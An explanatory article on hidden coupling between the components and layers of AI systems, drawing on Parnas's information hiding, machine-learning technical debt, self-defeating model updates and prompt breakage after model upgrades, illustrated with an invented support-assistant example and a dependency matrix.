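# Hidden coupling between the modules and layers of AI systems, and how it spreads failures

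## Modules, layers and the dependencies between them

Hidden coupling is a dependency between two parts of a system that appears in neither their interface nor the architecture diagram. Software engineers have written about it since the early 1970s. It has become a practical concern in AI because companies build AI systems from many parts, such as trained models, document stores, serving software and tools that act on other systems, and assign them to separate teams. A fault in one part can then spread to another through a dependency that no team wrote down, so the team that sees the damage may not own the part that is broken.

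### Modules and information hiding

A module, which many engineers call a component, is a part of a system that other parts use only through its interface. The interface consists of the inputs, outputs and guarantees through which one module uses another. A specification is a statement of what a module must do, exact enough for someone to judge whether an output is right or wrong.

*On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (Parnas, 1972) is the classic account of how to divide a system. It describes a module as a "responsibility assignment", a piece of work for a person or a group, rather than as a stretch of code. David Parnas wrote that people hoped modular programming would shorten development, because separate groups could work at the same time with little need to talk. They also hoped that a group could change its own module drastically without changing the others,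 and that a newcomer could study the system one module at a time. He quoted a 1970 textbook by Richard Gauthier and Stephen Pont, who added a hope directly relevant to safety, that testers could check each module independently and trace an error to one module, then search only there.

Parnas observed that advocates of this approach usually didn't say where to divide a program into modules. To show that the choice matters, he used a small program, the KWIC index, which a good programmer could write in a week or two. It reads lines of text, makes every version of each line that can be produced by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and prints all the versions in alphabetical order.

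Most programmers would divide this program along its flowchart. One module reads the lines into memory, another makes the shifted versions, another sorts them and another prints them, while a master module calls each in turn. These modules share a table in memory that packs four characters into each word of storage. Parnas's alternative gives the stored lines a module of their own. The other modules call its functions, for instance to get the third character of the second word in line ten, and never access the table directly. By Parnas's count, dropping the packing would require changes to every module in the flowchart design, but only to the line-storage module in his alternative.

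The running program could still be identical under both designs, with the same algorithms and the same data in memory. The designs differ in how they split the work and in what each programmer must know about the other parts. Parnas's rule, which he called information hiding, is to list the difficult design decisions and those likely to change, and build each module around one of them so that no other module depends on that decision.

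Parts that follow this rule ought to be replaceable, and Parnas tested this on a class of undergraduates in 1971. He reported in *Software Engineering or Methods for the Multi-Person Construction of Multi-Version Programs*, a paper from the mid-1970s, that 20 students set out to write interchangeable modules for the index program. Five produced modules that failed to meet the specification, and the other 15 modules could be combined in 192 ways. Graduate students who knew nothing of the modules' internals tested 25 of these combinations, and all of them ran. The undergraduates had worked independently and did not know which combinations the testers would pick.

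That is good evidence for a small program with specifications precise enough to reject five modules out of 20, but weak evidence for anything large. Parnas himself said that any new method works well when enthusiastic researchers apply it to a small problem. He and his colleagues then moved on to a family of operating systems. Some computers have special instructions for input and output and others do not, and hiding that difference from the rest of the system made the system inefficient. The group had found no structure that really suited both types of machine, and Parnas concluded that "not everything can be hidden".

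### Assumptions that no interface records

*Coupling and Cohesion*, a University of Washington course note, defines coupling as the strength of the connections between parts of a program. Some coupling is unavoidable, since modules have to interact to produce anything. Stevens, Myers and Constantine (1974), in an early treatment of the subject, treated a connection as a reference in one place to a label or address that the program defines elsewhere. A reader can find such connections by going through the code.

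In a mid-1970s paper, Parnas counted any assumption that one module's design contains about another module as a connection between them. He thought that counting only calls, parameters and shared data was "a highly dangerous oversimplification", and he found that in most systems the assumptions go well beyond what the structure diagrams show. Under his definition, a team may change its module in any way that leaves the assumptions of other modules true, but it has to know what those assumptions are. A specification that reveals too much also causes trouble, because programmers will use the extra detail, and each use adds an assumption that the designer never intended.

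In *The Secret History of Information Hiding*, Parnas (2002) recalls a lunch during the year he spent with a Philips computer company in the Netherlands, starting in 1969. Jan, who was building a compiler, had to generate the code for opening a file, so he asked Johan, the database expert, what that involved. Johan drew the control block, a small record with a fixed layout, on a napkin and marked where specific addresses and control bits lay. Parnas objected but could not explain why. The napkin went into a binder, and other members of the compiler team made copies.

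Months later the layout of the control block had to change. Johan had forgotten the napkin, so the compiler team kept working from the old drawing. When the company combined the two products, they did not work properly. Finding the cause took some time, and correcting the compiler took longer. Parnas wrote that passing such details around creates "almost invisible connections between supposedly independent modules".

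Parnas admitted, though, that Jan's request was reasonable, because the compiler group did need to know something about files. He was able to say only after the student experiment that Johan should have supplied an abstract description of the interface, one that omitted the layout and would hold for every version of the database module.

Even careful designers miss assumptions that their modules share. Thirty years after the KWIC paper, Parnas acknowledged such a flaw in his own example program, which had become a standard way to teach information hiding. By his account, only one person had ever noticed it. Every module relies on the data being strings made up of strings. Replacing each word with a number would speed up the sorting considerably, but programmers could not confine that change to one module.

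### Eleven layers of an AI system

Large systems also have layers, which are groups of modules that the groups above them rely on, such as hardware, model serving or the application. *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (Lin and Zhang, 2025) proposes a stack of eleven layers for AI systems, including agentic ones, which plan and act on their own towards a goal. Each layer has its own ways of failing.

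| Group | Layer | Role | A typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundation | 1. Hardware | Processors, memory, storage | A bit in memory flips |
| | 2. Power and energy | Stable electricity | The voltage fluctuates |
| | 3. System software | Operating system, drivers, firmware | A driver is incompatible with a processor |
| | 4. AI frameworks | Libraries for building and running models | Two library versions conflict |
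| Core intelligence | 5. Models | Learned knowledge and decision rules | A model produces a plausible falsehood |
| | 6. Data | Input pipelines, storage, labels | Incoming data drift away from earlier data |
| Operation | 7. Applications | Uses in a particular field | A programming interface goes offline |
| | 8. Execution | Scheduling and load balancing | Response times jump |
| | 9. Monitoring | Logs and alerts | Drift goes unnoticed |
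| | 10. Learning | Retraining and adaptation | A team retrains on biased data |
| Agentic | 11. AI agent | Reasoning, planning, coordination | The agent's goal departs from what people intended |

Failures can pass upward through this stack. For example, cosmic radiation or electromagnetic interference can flip a bit in memory, at layer 1, without causing a crash. If the error corrupts one of the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour, the model at layer 5 can repeatedly misclassify certain inputs. Someone who examines only the model would see poor accuracy and might well blame the training data.

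Failures can also pass downward. Lin and Zhang describe software agents that bid in an electricity market. Each agent at layer 11 bids sensibly for its own purposes, but together the bids overload the control applications at layer 7 and can even destabilise the power supply at layer 2. No part has worn out or broken in the usual sense. Both cases are illustrations rather than documented incidents, and neither comes with a frequency, so they show that failures can spread in these ways but not how often they do.

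The numbering also suggests more order than there is. In one of Lin and Zhang's "bottom-up" examples, noisy sensor data at layer 6 affect the model at layer 5, which then affects the application at layer 7. In another, a team retrains a generative model on its own outputs, which contaminates the data and makes the next model worse. Parnas accepted talk of levels only where the relation "uses" orders the parts without loops. The eleven layers don't meet that standard. They are a good list of places to look, but an engineer cannot check them in order and treat each as settled before moving up.

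Lin also wrote a companion chapter for the same book with Liudong Xing, a reliability engineer at the University of Massachusetts Dartmouth. In *Looking Forward*, Xing and Lin (2025) expect failures to travel upward more often than downward, because the upper layers cannot function without the lower ones. They infer this from the structure of the stack and give no counts. They also warn designers that rigid modular boundaries can hide dependencies between layers and the risk that one failure will set off others. The remedies they propose, such as mapping dependencies across layers, are also untested.

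This conflicts only partly with Parnas's recommendation that each module reveal as little as possible. Hiding how the index program packs its characters does no harm, because the line-storage module returns the same character under any packing. But the boundary around the hardware hides the flipped bit, which changes the model's output. A boundary is safe to the extent that its interface covers everything the other parts rely on, and the dispute is over how often that is true of AI systems.

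Parnas wrote in the 1970s that information hiding makes errors in a running program harder to handle. The module that detects an error describes it in terms of data structures that most of the system does not share, and the information needed to understand the cause is probably in another module. But in a student project he described, testers could tell which module had caused an error without knowing any of the modules in detail, because they had exact specifications to check against.

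### A support assistant in six parts

In an invented example, a shop runs an assistant that answers customers' questions and can issue refunds. The assistant has six parts, each with its own team. All numbers in the example are illustrative.

- The query encoder turns a customer's question into a vector, a list of numbers that puts texts of similar meaning close together.
- The document index holds the shop's help pages, cut into 40,000 passages, with a vector for each passage.
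- The retriever compares the question's vector with those in the index and returns the five nearest passages.
- The language model drafts a reply from the question and the passages, and can request an action such as a refund.
- The tool runner carries out the requested action in the shop's order system.
- The output checker compares each draft reply and requested action with the retrieved passages, and blocks those that the passages do not support.

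An encoder and a passage index can depend on each other even when the architecture diagram connects each of them only to the retriever. Suppose the index team computes its passage vectors with the current encoder, and the encoder team later trains a better version. The new encoder still outputs 768 numbers for each question, as its interface requires, and it passes all the team's tests. But it arranges meanings differently, so its vector for a question about returns is no longer close to the stored vectors for passages about returns. The same version of the encoder must process both questions and passages, but no interface specifies this. This unstated dependency is an example of hidden coupling.

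The mismatch can start a cascade, in which a failure in one part causes failures in others, one after another. Suppose a customer asks whether she can return a pair of shoes after six weeks. The shop accepts returns within 30 days, but because of the mismatch, the retriever fetches a passage about an old holiday promotion that allowed 60. The language model drafts a reply accepting the return, along with a request for a refund. The output checker finds the 60 days in the retrieved passage and approves both the reply and the request, so the tool runner pays the refund.

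In a common-cause failure, several parts fail from a shared cause, without one bringing down the next. Suppose the encoder and the output checker run on the same servers, and an operator installs a faulty driver there. Both stop responding, though neither sent the other anything wrong. A diagram with six boxes would not show the driver, because it belongs to layer 3.

Car makers already distinguish cascading failures from common-cause failures. *Road vehicles* (ISO, 2018), the International Organization for Standardization's vocabulary for the safety of vehicle electronics, classes both as dependent failures and defines common-cause failures as those that are not cascading. It also notes that a cascade can be the root cause of a common-cause failure. For instance, a voltage fault might corrupt the driver, which would then stop the encoder and the checker together. The two types of failure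 need different defences. The retriever's team could stop the bad refund at its source by testing every new encoder against the existing index before release, but that test would not prevent a driver failure.

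## Judging whether components can be checked and improved separately

The shop's new encoder passed every test that its own team ran, and the assistant then paid a refund that it should have refused. Tests of single parts are enough only if a certain argument holds, and engineers rarely spell it out. It has four premises:

1. Each part has a specification.
2. People can judge the part's output against that specification.
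3. The specification covers everything about the part that other parts rely on.
4. Correct parts make a correct whole.

If all four conditions are true, a team that has checked its own part has nothing left to check, and repairing one part cannot harm the system. The retriever relied on questions and passages going through the same version of the encoder, but the encoder's specification left out this requirement.

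### A tax calculator and a caption writer

*Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) compares two systems of three parts each. One is a tax calculator, in which the first module works out a person's adjusted gross income, the second works out the deductions, and the third writes the tax return.

The argument works well for the tax calculator. A tax return is either right or wrong, and so is each module's output for the input it received. If the deductions are wrong only because the income figure was wrong, the income module is at fault. Kästner and colleagues add that repairing a module should never make the system less correct, though it may expose another fault that the old one was hiding. That claim is slightly too strong, since two faults can cancel out, and repairing one can then make a correct return wrong. But an engineer can find the remaining fault by checking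 each module against its specification.

The other system writes captions for photographs. A visual detector chooses words for what the picture contains from a vocabulary of 1,000 and gives each word a confidence score. A language model, which does not receive the picture, turns the words into 500 likely sentences. A reranker compares the sentences with the picture and picks one. Each component learned its task from examples, and the developers could train it separately and describe its inputs and outputs exactly.

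Developers use machine learning for captions because nobody has a rule that settles whether a given caption is right. Human judges disagree about individual captions, and even where they agree, a wrong caption doesn't count as a bug, because everyone expects a few. Developers measure accuracy instead, but accuracy "does not compose nicely", as Kästner and colleagues put it. Suppose three components run in sequence, each is right on 95 of 100 cases, and any error spoils the result. The system is right on 95 cases if all the errors fall on the same cases, but on only 85 if they never coincide. If later components repaired earlier errors, the figure would change again. The three accuracies alone aren't enough to predict which of these will happen.

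The components can also depend on each other in undocumented ways. Kästner and colleagues suggest that the reranker might learn to rank sentences about people lower, because the language model tends to wrongly mention people when the detector makes a mistake. The reranker would then depend on this weakness in the language model, and the dependence would not appear in any interface.

Even in ordinary software, correct parts don't always make a correct whole. Kästner and colleagues describe two plugins for the blogging program WordPress. One replaces the tag "[:weather:]" with a forecast, and the other turns the characters ":]" into a smiley. If the smiley plugin runs first, it destroys the end of the weather tag, even though each plugin does what its author intended. As the software engineer Michael Jackson put it, "the physical world has no compositionality". The heaters, ceiling fans and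 window openers in an automated house, for example, interfere with each other through the air in the room, which none of their designers can fully describe.

Kästner and colleagues concede that most real specifications are informal, incomplete or unwritten, and that most imperfect divisions of a system still work well enough. But when a dispute arises over an ordinary module, engineers can usually write down what it should do and use that to decide who must fix it, which they often can't do for a learned component.

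### How components adapt to each other's errors

The idea that learned components are hard to separate owes much to *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (Sculley, Holt and colleagues, 2015), in which engineers at Google explain why such systems cost so much to maintain. They call the central problem entanglement and sum it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". When a model combines many input signals, the weight it gives each one depends on the others. If the values of one signal shift, retraining can change the weight of every other signal. Adding or removing a signal, or changing a training setting, can have the same effect.

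Between components, entanglement has the narrower meaning of hidden coupling that arises because one learned component has adapted to another's behaviour, including its errors. Sculley and colleagues give the example of a miscalibrated signal, such as a risk score that always runs too high. A model trained on that score learns to compensate for the error. If the score's owners then correct it without telling anyone, the model keeps compensating and its predictions get worse.

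Sculley and colleagues also describe correction cascades, which create such dependencies. A team that has a model for one problem and needs one for a slightly different problem can quickly train a small second model to correct the first one's output. Another team may then build a correction on top of that one. Each correction fits the errors of the model beneath it, so the stack can reach an "improvement deadlock", where making any single model more accurate makes the whole system worse. They recommend teaching the original model to distinguish the cases, or accepting the extra work of building a separate model.

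The other habit is to use a model's output without telling its owners. A team writes its model's predictions to a log, and another team finds the log and builds on it. Sculley and colleagues call the second team's system an undeclared consumer. The model's owners can't test how a change affects a system they don't know about, so even a change that improves the model may do damage they never see.

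Their paper reports their experience. It doesn't count how often improvements backfire, and it includes no experiment in which one did.

### A better retriever in a worse assistant

Improving one component can make the whole system worse if another component has learned to work around its faults. Suppose the shop's retriever puts an expired promotion at the top of its results for 20 of every 100 questions. The language-model team trained its model on the retriever's output, and the model learned to skip promotions and use the next passage. This works in 18 of the 20 cases, so the assistant gives two wrong answers.

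The retriever team then releases a version that errs on only ten questions, but it makes a new kind of error. It retrieves the returns policy for the wrong type of product. The language model was not trained on this error and repeats it every time, so the assistant gives ten wrong answers.

If the language model always answers correctly when given a good passage, the number of wrong answers is the number of retrieval errors multiplied by the share that the language model fails to correct. This gives 20 × 0.1 = 2 wrong answers before the update and 10 × 1 = 10 after it. The retriever team would be right to report that it had halved its errors, even though customers received five times as many wrong answers. To keep wrong answers at two, the language model would have to correct eight of the updated retriever's ten errors.

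### Improvements that survive retraining as losses

Retraining the language model on the new retriever's output may not be enough to fix the problem. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) studied cases where retraining falls short. They define a self-defeating improvement as an update that makes a model better on its own test but makes at least one downstream model worse, even after the downstream model is retrained.

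Their explanation divides the downstream model's loss, its average error on its own task, into parts. Four quantities are needed:

- L₀ is the lowest loss that any model could reach on the downstream task.
- L₁ is the lowest loss that any downstream model could reach with this upstream model's output.
- L₂ is the lowest loss that a downstream model of the chosen type could reach with that output.
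- L₃ is the loss of the downstream model that the team actually trained.

The decomposition is then:

L₃ − L₀ = (L₁ − L₀) + (L₂ − L₁) + (L₃ − L₂)

Wu and colleagues call the three brackets, in order, the upstream error, the downstream approximation error and the downstream estimation error. The equation always holds because L₁ and L₂ cancel. It helps with diagnosis because an update that raises L₃ must have enlarged at least one bracket, and each error has a different remedy.

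The upstream error grows when the upstream model's new output is less useful for the downstream task, however good the downstream model is. An image model might get better at separating cats from dogs by treating all dogs alike, which would make its output useless to a model that has to distinguish breeds. Retraining the downstream model cannot recover information that the upstream model no longer supplies.

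The approximation error grows when the upstream output contains the needed information but the downstream model is too simple to use it. Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that can only draw a straight line between two groups of points. The improved upstream model places the points more accurately, but a straight line no longer separates them. A more flexible classifier would solve the problem.

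The estimation error grows when the downstream team has too little data to find the right model. In one illustration, the team has six labelled examples, which were enough for the old output but are too few for the more complicated pattern in the new one.

Improving one of two upstream models can also make a system fail if their errors had cancelled out or if each had supplied something the other lacked. In one of the paper's illustrations, an improved model becomes identical to the other, so the downstream model no longer receives two different outputs. Sculley and colleagues had warned of the same effect in ensembles, which combine several models' predictions and work well partly because the models make different mistakes.

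Wu and colleagues tested the idea on a system like one a self-driving car might use. Two side-by-side cameras photograph the road. A model estimates the disparity of each pixel, which is how far an object shifts between the two images. Nearby objects shift more than distant ones. The system converts the disparities into a three-dimensional cloud of points, which two other models use to detect cars and pedestrians.

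The researchers trained the old disparity model to minimise errors in distance and the new one to minimise errors in disparity. The average disparity error fell from 1.28 with the old model to 1.21 with the new one. They tried two detector designs, Point-RCNN and Frustum PointNet. The table gives the detectors' 3D average precision, where 100 is perfect.

| Task | Detector | With old disparity model | With new disparity model |
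|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 |
| Cars | Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 |
| Pedestrians | Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 |
| Pedestrians | Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 |
| Pedestrians, trained on nearby ones only | Point-RCNN | 30.53 | 34.20 |
| Pedestrians, trained on nearby ones only | Frustum PointNet | 44.10 | 46.14 |

Most cars in the pictures are far away, and the new model is worse at long range. Its disparity error fell from 1.32 to 1.21 within 20 metres but rose from about 1.1 to 1.2 beyond that. Wu and colleagues therefore attribute the losses on cars to the upstream error. The losses are only about one point, so chance differences between training runs might explain some of them.

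For pedestrians, the test counted only those within 20 metres, where the new disparity model is better, but Point-RCNN still lost almost seven points. The researchers suspected that noisy images of distant pedestrians were spoiling its training. After they removed those images from the training data, both detectors did better with the new model than with the old one.

The repair was less complete than this suggests. Frustum PointNet improved from 43.02 to 46.14 with the new disparity model and the new training data, but Point-RCNN reached only 34.20, no better than the 34.42 it scored before either change. It is also debatable whether the new disparity model was an improvement, because the chosen test gave little weight to accuracy on distant objects, which the car detector needed. A specification based on that test would have been precise and easy to check, but it would still have left out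 something that another component relied on.

### Assigning blame by repairing one part at a time

The captioning system that Kästner and colleagues discuss comes from *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2017). It captioned one picture "A blender sitting on top of a cake", though the picture had no blender. The detector had listed a blender with a confidence of only 0.57. The language model then put the words into an implausible sentence, and the reranker chose that sentence despite the low score. Looking at the outputs doesn't show which component to fix.

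Fixing the earliest mistake can make the final output worse. For another picture, the detector wrongly listed a computer, and the system produced "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer". When the researchers supplied a correct list of words, the new caption described a person wearing glasses and holding the bear. The language model had assigned a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses, so it added a person.

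Nushi and colleagues investigated such questions by experiment. Building a better detector just to see whether it would help is expensive, so they paid people online to produce the output that a better component would have given. For the detector, workers looked at each picture and corrected the list of objects and activities. For the language model, they removed clumsy or nonsensical sentences without seeing the picture. For the reranker, they chose the best of its top ten captions. Using 1,000 pictures, the researchers fed each correction back into the system, ran the remaining components as usual, and asked workers to rate the final captions.

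| Component repaired | Satisfactory captions | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 10.2 |
| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 15.8 |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 |

The system's designers had expected the detector to matter most, but the reranker did. Correcting only the detector's objects raised the share of satisfactory captions to 69.1%, while correcting only its activities lowered it slightly, to 57.1%. Even when given the right verbs, the language model produced phrases such as "A woman holding an office". The detector's owners could have spent months improving its recognition of activities without getting better captions until someone improved the language model.

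The full set of repairs cost $1,850, which is little compared with the cost of building three new components. But human corrections simulate a nearly flawless component, so the gains are closer to an upper limit than to a forecast. The method also needs outputs that people can read. Workers could correct the five passages that the shop's retriever returns, but not the 768 numbers that its encoder produces.

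### The swap test

The same approach directly tests whether two parts can be improved separately. It needs an old and a new version of each part, and the new version can be real or simulated by a person.

1. Fix a set of cases and a score for the whole system.
2. Run the system with both old parts.
3. Swap in the new version of one part, record the change in score, and put the old version back. Do the same for the other part.
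4. Swap in both new versions and record the change.
5. Subtract the sum of the two single changes from the joint change.

If the result is near zero, each team could have predicted its update's effect on these cases without knowing the other team's version, but a result far from zero means that the effect of one update depends on the other.

Suppose the shop's language-model team retrains its model for the new retriever. The retrained model corrects nine of the ten new errors but no longer skips expired promotions, which were not in its training data.

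| Retriever | Language model | Right answers out of 100 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 98 | |
| New | Old | 90 | −8 |
| Old | New | 80 | −18 |
| New | New | 99 | +1 |

The single changes add up to −26 points, but the joint change is +1, a difference of 27. Each team would reject its own update if it tested it against the other's current version. Combined, the two updates are a small improvement, so the shop should release them together and, if necessary, withdraw them together.

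A negative result can also occur because two updates repair the same cases, so the second adds little, or because they interfere with each other, as the WordPress plugins do. An engineer has to look at the cases to tell which happened.

For the caption writer, the three single gains add up to 27.5 points and the joint gain is 29.1. The 1.6-point difference, measured on 1,000 pictures, could easily be chance. By this measure the components look almost separable, yet the repaired word list still made the teddy bear's caption worse. Averages can hide such failures when gains elsewhere offset them, so the test should also count how many cases go from right to wrong with each swap.

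The test needs many more runs as parts are added. Running every combination of old and new versions of the shop's six parts would take 64 runs. Limiting the test to single parts and pairs takes 22, but it would miss a dependency among three parts whose errors cancel out. Wu and colleagues raise this possibility and leave it for later work.

### Model upgrades that break working prompts

Companies that build on a commercial language model run part of this test, intentionally or not, when the provider updates the model and they keep the same prompt (their written instructions to the model).

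Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, studied how models grade search results. Each model read a query and a passage and graded the passage's relevance from 0 to 3, and the researchers compared its grade with a human's. They used two published methods, UMBRELA and EXAM. In UMBRELA, the model gives the grade directly, while in EXAM it rates how well the passage answers a fixed list of questions, and the grade is derived from those ratings.

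On a test collection from 2019, moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini cut exact agreement with the human grades from 55.80% to 35.63% with the UMBRELA prompt, but raised it from 38.95% to 45.06% with the EXAM prompt. Starting from GPT-4o Mini with UMBRELA, changing only the model lowers agreement by 20.2 points, and changing only the prompt lowers it by 16.9. If the two effects were independent, changing both would lower agreement by 37.0 points (summed before rounding), but it lowers it by only 10.7, a difference of 26 points. Which model is better therefore depends on the prompt, and which prompt is better depends on the model.

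Qwen models also changed unevenly. Their agreement under EXAM fell from 47.87% with Qwen2.5-7B to 15.15% with Qwen3-8B, then rose to 56.43% with the next version. Llama models improved with each release, and so did Google's Gemini Flash Lite on most measures. Yu and colleagues repeated the Gemini Flash runs three times and found that agreement hardly varied, so random variation is unlikely to explain the changes in that family.

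A higher average can still conceal damage. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, use the term negative flip for a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. The negative flip rate is the share of such cases among those that the old model got right:

negative flip rate = P(new model wrong | old model right)

In the shop, if all ten of the new retriever's errors fall on questions the assistant used to answer correctly, the rate for the whole assistant is 10 out of 98, or about 10%.

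Yu and colleagues also counted flips. Under UMBRELA, the move to GPT-5 Mini flipped 28.0% of cases. They describe this as a share of the older model's correct grades, but agreement fell by about 21 points, more than flipping 28.0% of those grades could cause. The figure makes sense only as a share of all cases, which means the newer model misgraded nearly half of the cases the older one had graded correctly. When Gemini Flash Lite went from version 3.1 to 3.5, 5.7% of cases flipped even though overall agreement rose. A small update, from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8, flipped only 2.3%.

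If developers could predict which cases will flip, their application could send those to a person or back to the old model. Sheng and Lu compared several warning signs, such as the new model's confidence and how far its probabilities had moved from the old model's. None worked best across all tasks and updates. Sheng and Lu studied open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and most of their signs require access to a model's internal workings, which commercial providers don't give.

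Part of the explanation is that prompts leave some requirements unstated. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) listed 60 plausible requirements for three tasks. They tested models with and without each requirement, such as warning travellers about the weather, in the prompt. In 41.1% of cases, the models met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. A developer who tests such a prompt sees the right behaviour and has no reason to write the requirement down. But when a provider updated the model, performance fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost twice the share for stated ones. Between the May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o, the model became 48% less likely to produce skimmable text.

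As with the layout of the control block on Johan's napkin, the application relies on behaviours that the current version happens to have but the provider never promised. Output format is one example. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists a drop in correctly formatted output after model updates as one symptom of brittle formatting, which can break the software that reads the output.

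### How far statistical specifications and retraining help

A defender of modular design can reply that exact specifications aren't necessary. The retriever team could instead promise that the right passage is among its five results for at least 95% of questions overall and at least 90% in each product category. Teams could write such promises into contracts, along with what each part assumes, and retrain or adjust their own parts whenever another part changes.

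There is good evidence that this can work. In *Prompt Migration*, Tripathi, Nema and colleagues (2025) describe how their company, Tursio, moved a search product to newer models. The product turns questions into database queries, making an average of 33 model calls per question. All its tests passed with GPT-4-32k, but with the same prompts only 98% passed with GPT-4.1 and 97.3% with GPT-4.5-preview. GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally and no longer did things the prompts had left implicit, such as sorting by date when a user asked for a trend "over time". OpenAI had warned in its guide that prompts written for other models "may not immediately work with this model". After Tursio rewrote its prompts, every test passed with GPT-4.1.

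This is a company's account of its own product, and its engineers revised the prompts knowing which tests had failed. The perfect score shows that they could repair the known failures. Tripathi and colleagues say that passing such tests doesn't guarantee that an application is ready for a new model, and they built a further set of 110 questions from customers' use to broaden the testing.

Statistical promises have a similar limit, because they cover only what someone thought to measure. Both the shop's new retriever and the new disparity model would have passed a check based on averages. Separate figures for near and distant objects would have revealed the disparity model's weakness, and the car detector's team could have asked for them if it had known that distance mattered. Putting every requirement into the prompt doesn't solve the problem either. Yang and colleagues found that accuracy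 could fall by 19% as they added requirements, because models struggle to follow many instructions at once. They recommend testing for requirements even when the prompt doesn't mention them.

Retraining a downstream model works when the problem is in that model. It fixed the pedestrian detectors once the researchers had also found the right change to the training data, but it did not fix the car detectors, because they were receiving poorer information about distant cars. Fixing those would have required a different disparity model, or a way to train the two models together, which would make them less separate.

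Someone also has to do the retraining in time. A company can pin a model (keep using one fixed version) only until the provider withdraws it. Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, searched public code on GitHub for changes that replaced a retired model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and estimates that developers made 82% of them after the shutdown date. Not every late change means an application had broken, since some applications were not in active use and some changes were routine tidying. Only 4.5% of the messages describing the changes mentioned an evaluation or a regression test, so few developers seem to have checked whether the replacement behaved like the original.

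In about 8% of genuine replacements, the application had failed silently. One program that identified dog breeds caught the error from the missing model and answered "Golden Retriever" every time. Kim also found that late changes were much rarer with longer notice. Developers had 60 to 114 days' notice for Anthropic's models and made 89% of replacements after the shutdown. For an OpenAI service with a year's notice, the figure was 13%. Replacing that service meant rewriting code rather than changing a model's name, which may also have encouraged developers to start early.

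## Finding dependencies that the architecture diagram leaves out

The shop's architecture diagram has six arrows. The encoder and the index each feed the retriever, the retriever feeds the language model and the output checker, the language model feeds the checker, and the checker passes approved requests to the tool runner. But each of the six parts could rely on any of the other five, which makes 30 possible dependencies, and the diagram has no arrow for 24 of them. One of those 24 is the index's reliance on the encoder, which led to the mistaken refund.

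Xing and Lin recommend mapping dependencies that the architecture diagram leaves out, but they give no procedure. A workable procedure is to ask the same questions about each pair of components.

### Nine questions for each pair

For each pair of parts, an engineer asks the owners of one what they rely on the other for, beyond data of the right type. It helps to ask concretely, "What could the other team change that would make your part worse, even with all their own tests still passing?" The answers tend to fall into nine kinds.

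- Input distribution: a spam filter trained on typed messages gets worse when the app's owners add dictation, although every message is still text.
- Model or embedding version: the shop's new encoder no longer matches the vectors in the index.
- Numerical precision: two programs load the same model but round numbers differently, so they assign different probabilities to the next word.
- Timing and order: a server can answer the same prompt differently depending on which other users' requests it processes at the same moment, as LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains.
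- Capacity: a prompt has room for five passages of 400 words, and the index team starts cutting longer passages.
- Permissions: an AI agent never deletes customer records, but only because its account can't. Then an administrator gives the account more rights.
- Stored state: a model server saves its work on the first half of a conversation and reuses it after an update has changed the model.
- Shared data: two teams train a model and its checker on the same labelled examples, so one wrong label misleads both.
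- Shared supplier: outages at the network company Cloudflare disrupted ChatGPT as well as Uber and X, according to ilert's *Postmortem Library*, a software vendor's collection of incident summaries.

Pairs joined by an arrow need the same questions, because the arrow shows only that data pass between the two parts. The shop therefore has 9 × 30 = 270 questions to answer, which would take four and a half hours at a minute each. A company with 40 parts would have 14,040 questions, so it would have to start with parts that share a server, a dataset or a supplier, and with parts that changed recently.

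### The shop's dependency matrix

Engineers record the answers in a design structure matrix, a square table with the same parts down the side and across the top. In the version below, each cell shows whether the part in its row relies on the part in its column. D marks a dependency that the diagram shows, H marks a hidden one, 0 means somebody asked and found none, and a question mark means nobody has asked yet.

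| | Encoder | Index | Retriever | Language model | Tool runner | Checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | – | H | 0 | 0 | 0 | ? |
| Index | H | – | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Retriever | D | D | – | ? | 0 | 0 |
| Language model | 0 | H | D | – | H | ? |
| Tool runner | 0 | 0 | 0 | ? | – | D |
| Checker | H | ? | D | D | H | – |

The encoder and the index have to be on the same version, and the team responsible for either one can break the match. The language model depends on the index team to keep passages short enough to fit in the model's prompt.

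The language model also relies on the tool runner's permissions. The tool runner's account could never refund more than $50, so larger requests always failed and nobody trained the model to avoid them. If an administrator raises the limit for another program, the model's larger requests will start to succeed.

The checker shares a graphics processor with the encoder, so a larger encoder would slow the checker down. The assistant releases any reply the checker hasn't processed within two seconds. The checker also allows only one refund per order, and it looks for earlier refunds in the tool runner's log. The tool runner writes to the log after a payment clears, so two refund requests for the same order can both pass if they arrive in quick succession.

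A fault can also travel through several dependencies in a row, and matrix multiplication finds these indirect routes. Let A be the matrix with a 1 for every D or H and a 0 elsewhere. Multiplying it by itself gives:

(A²)ᵢⱼ = Σₖ Aᵢₖ Aₖⱼ

This sum counts the two-step routes by which part i relies on some part k that relies on part j. For the tool runner and the encoder, the sum is 1, because the tool runner relies on the checker and the checker relies on the encoder. A³ counts three-step routes, and so on. In a system of six parts, the shortest route from one part to another has at most five steps, so an engineer can stop at A⁵. If an entry of A + A² + A³ + A⁴ + A⁵ is above zero, a fault in the column's part could reach the row's part.

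The diagram's six arrows alone connect 14 of the 30 pairs in this way, and the six hidden dependencies raise the number to 19. The hidden dependencies also join the language model, the checker and the tool runner in a loop, so a fault in any one can reach the other two. The language model's dependence on the index and the checker's dependence on the encoder add no new pairs, because faults could already spread between those modules through the retriever. But these two dependencies let faults bypass the retriever, and tests of the retriever would not catch those faults.

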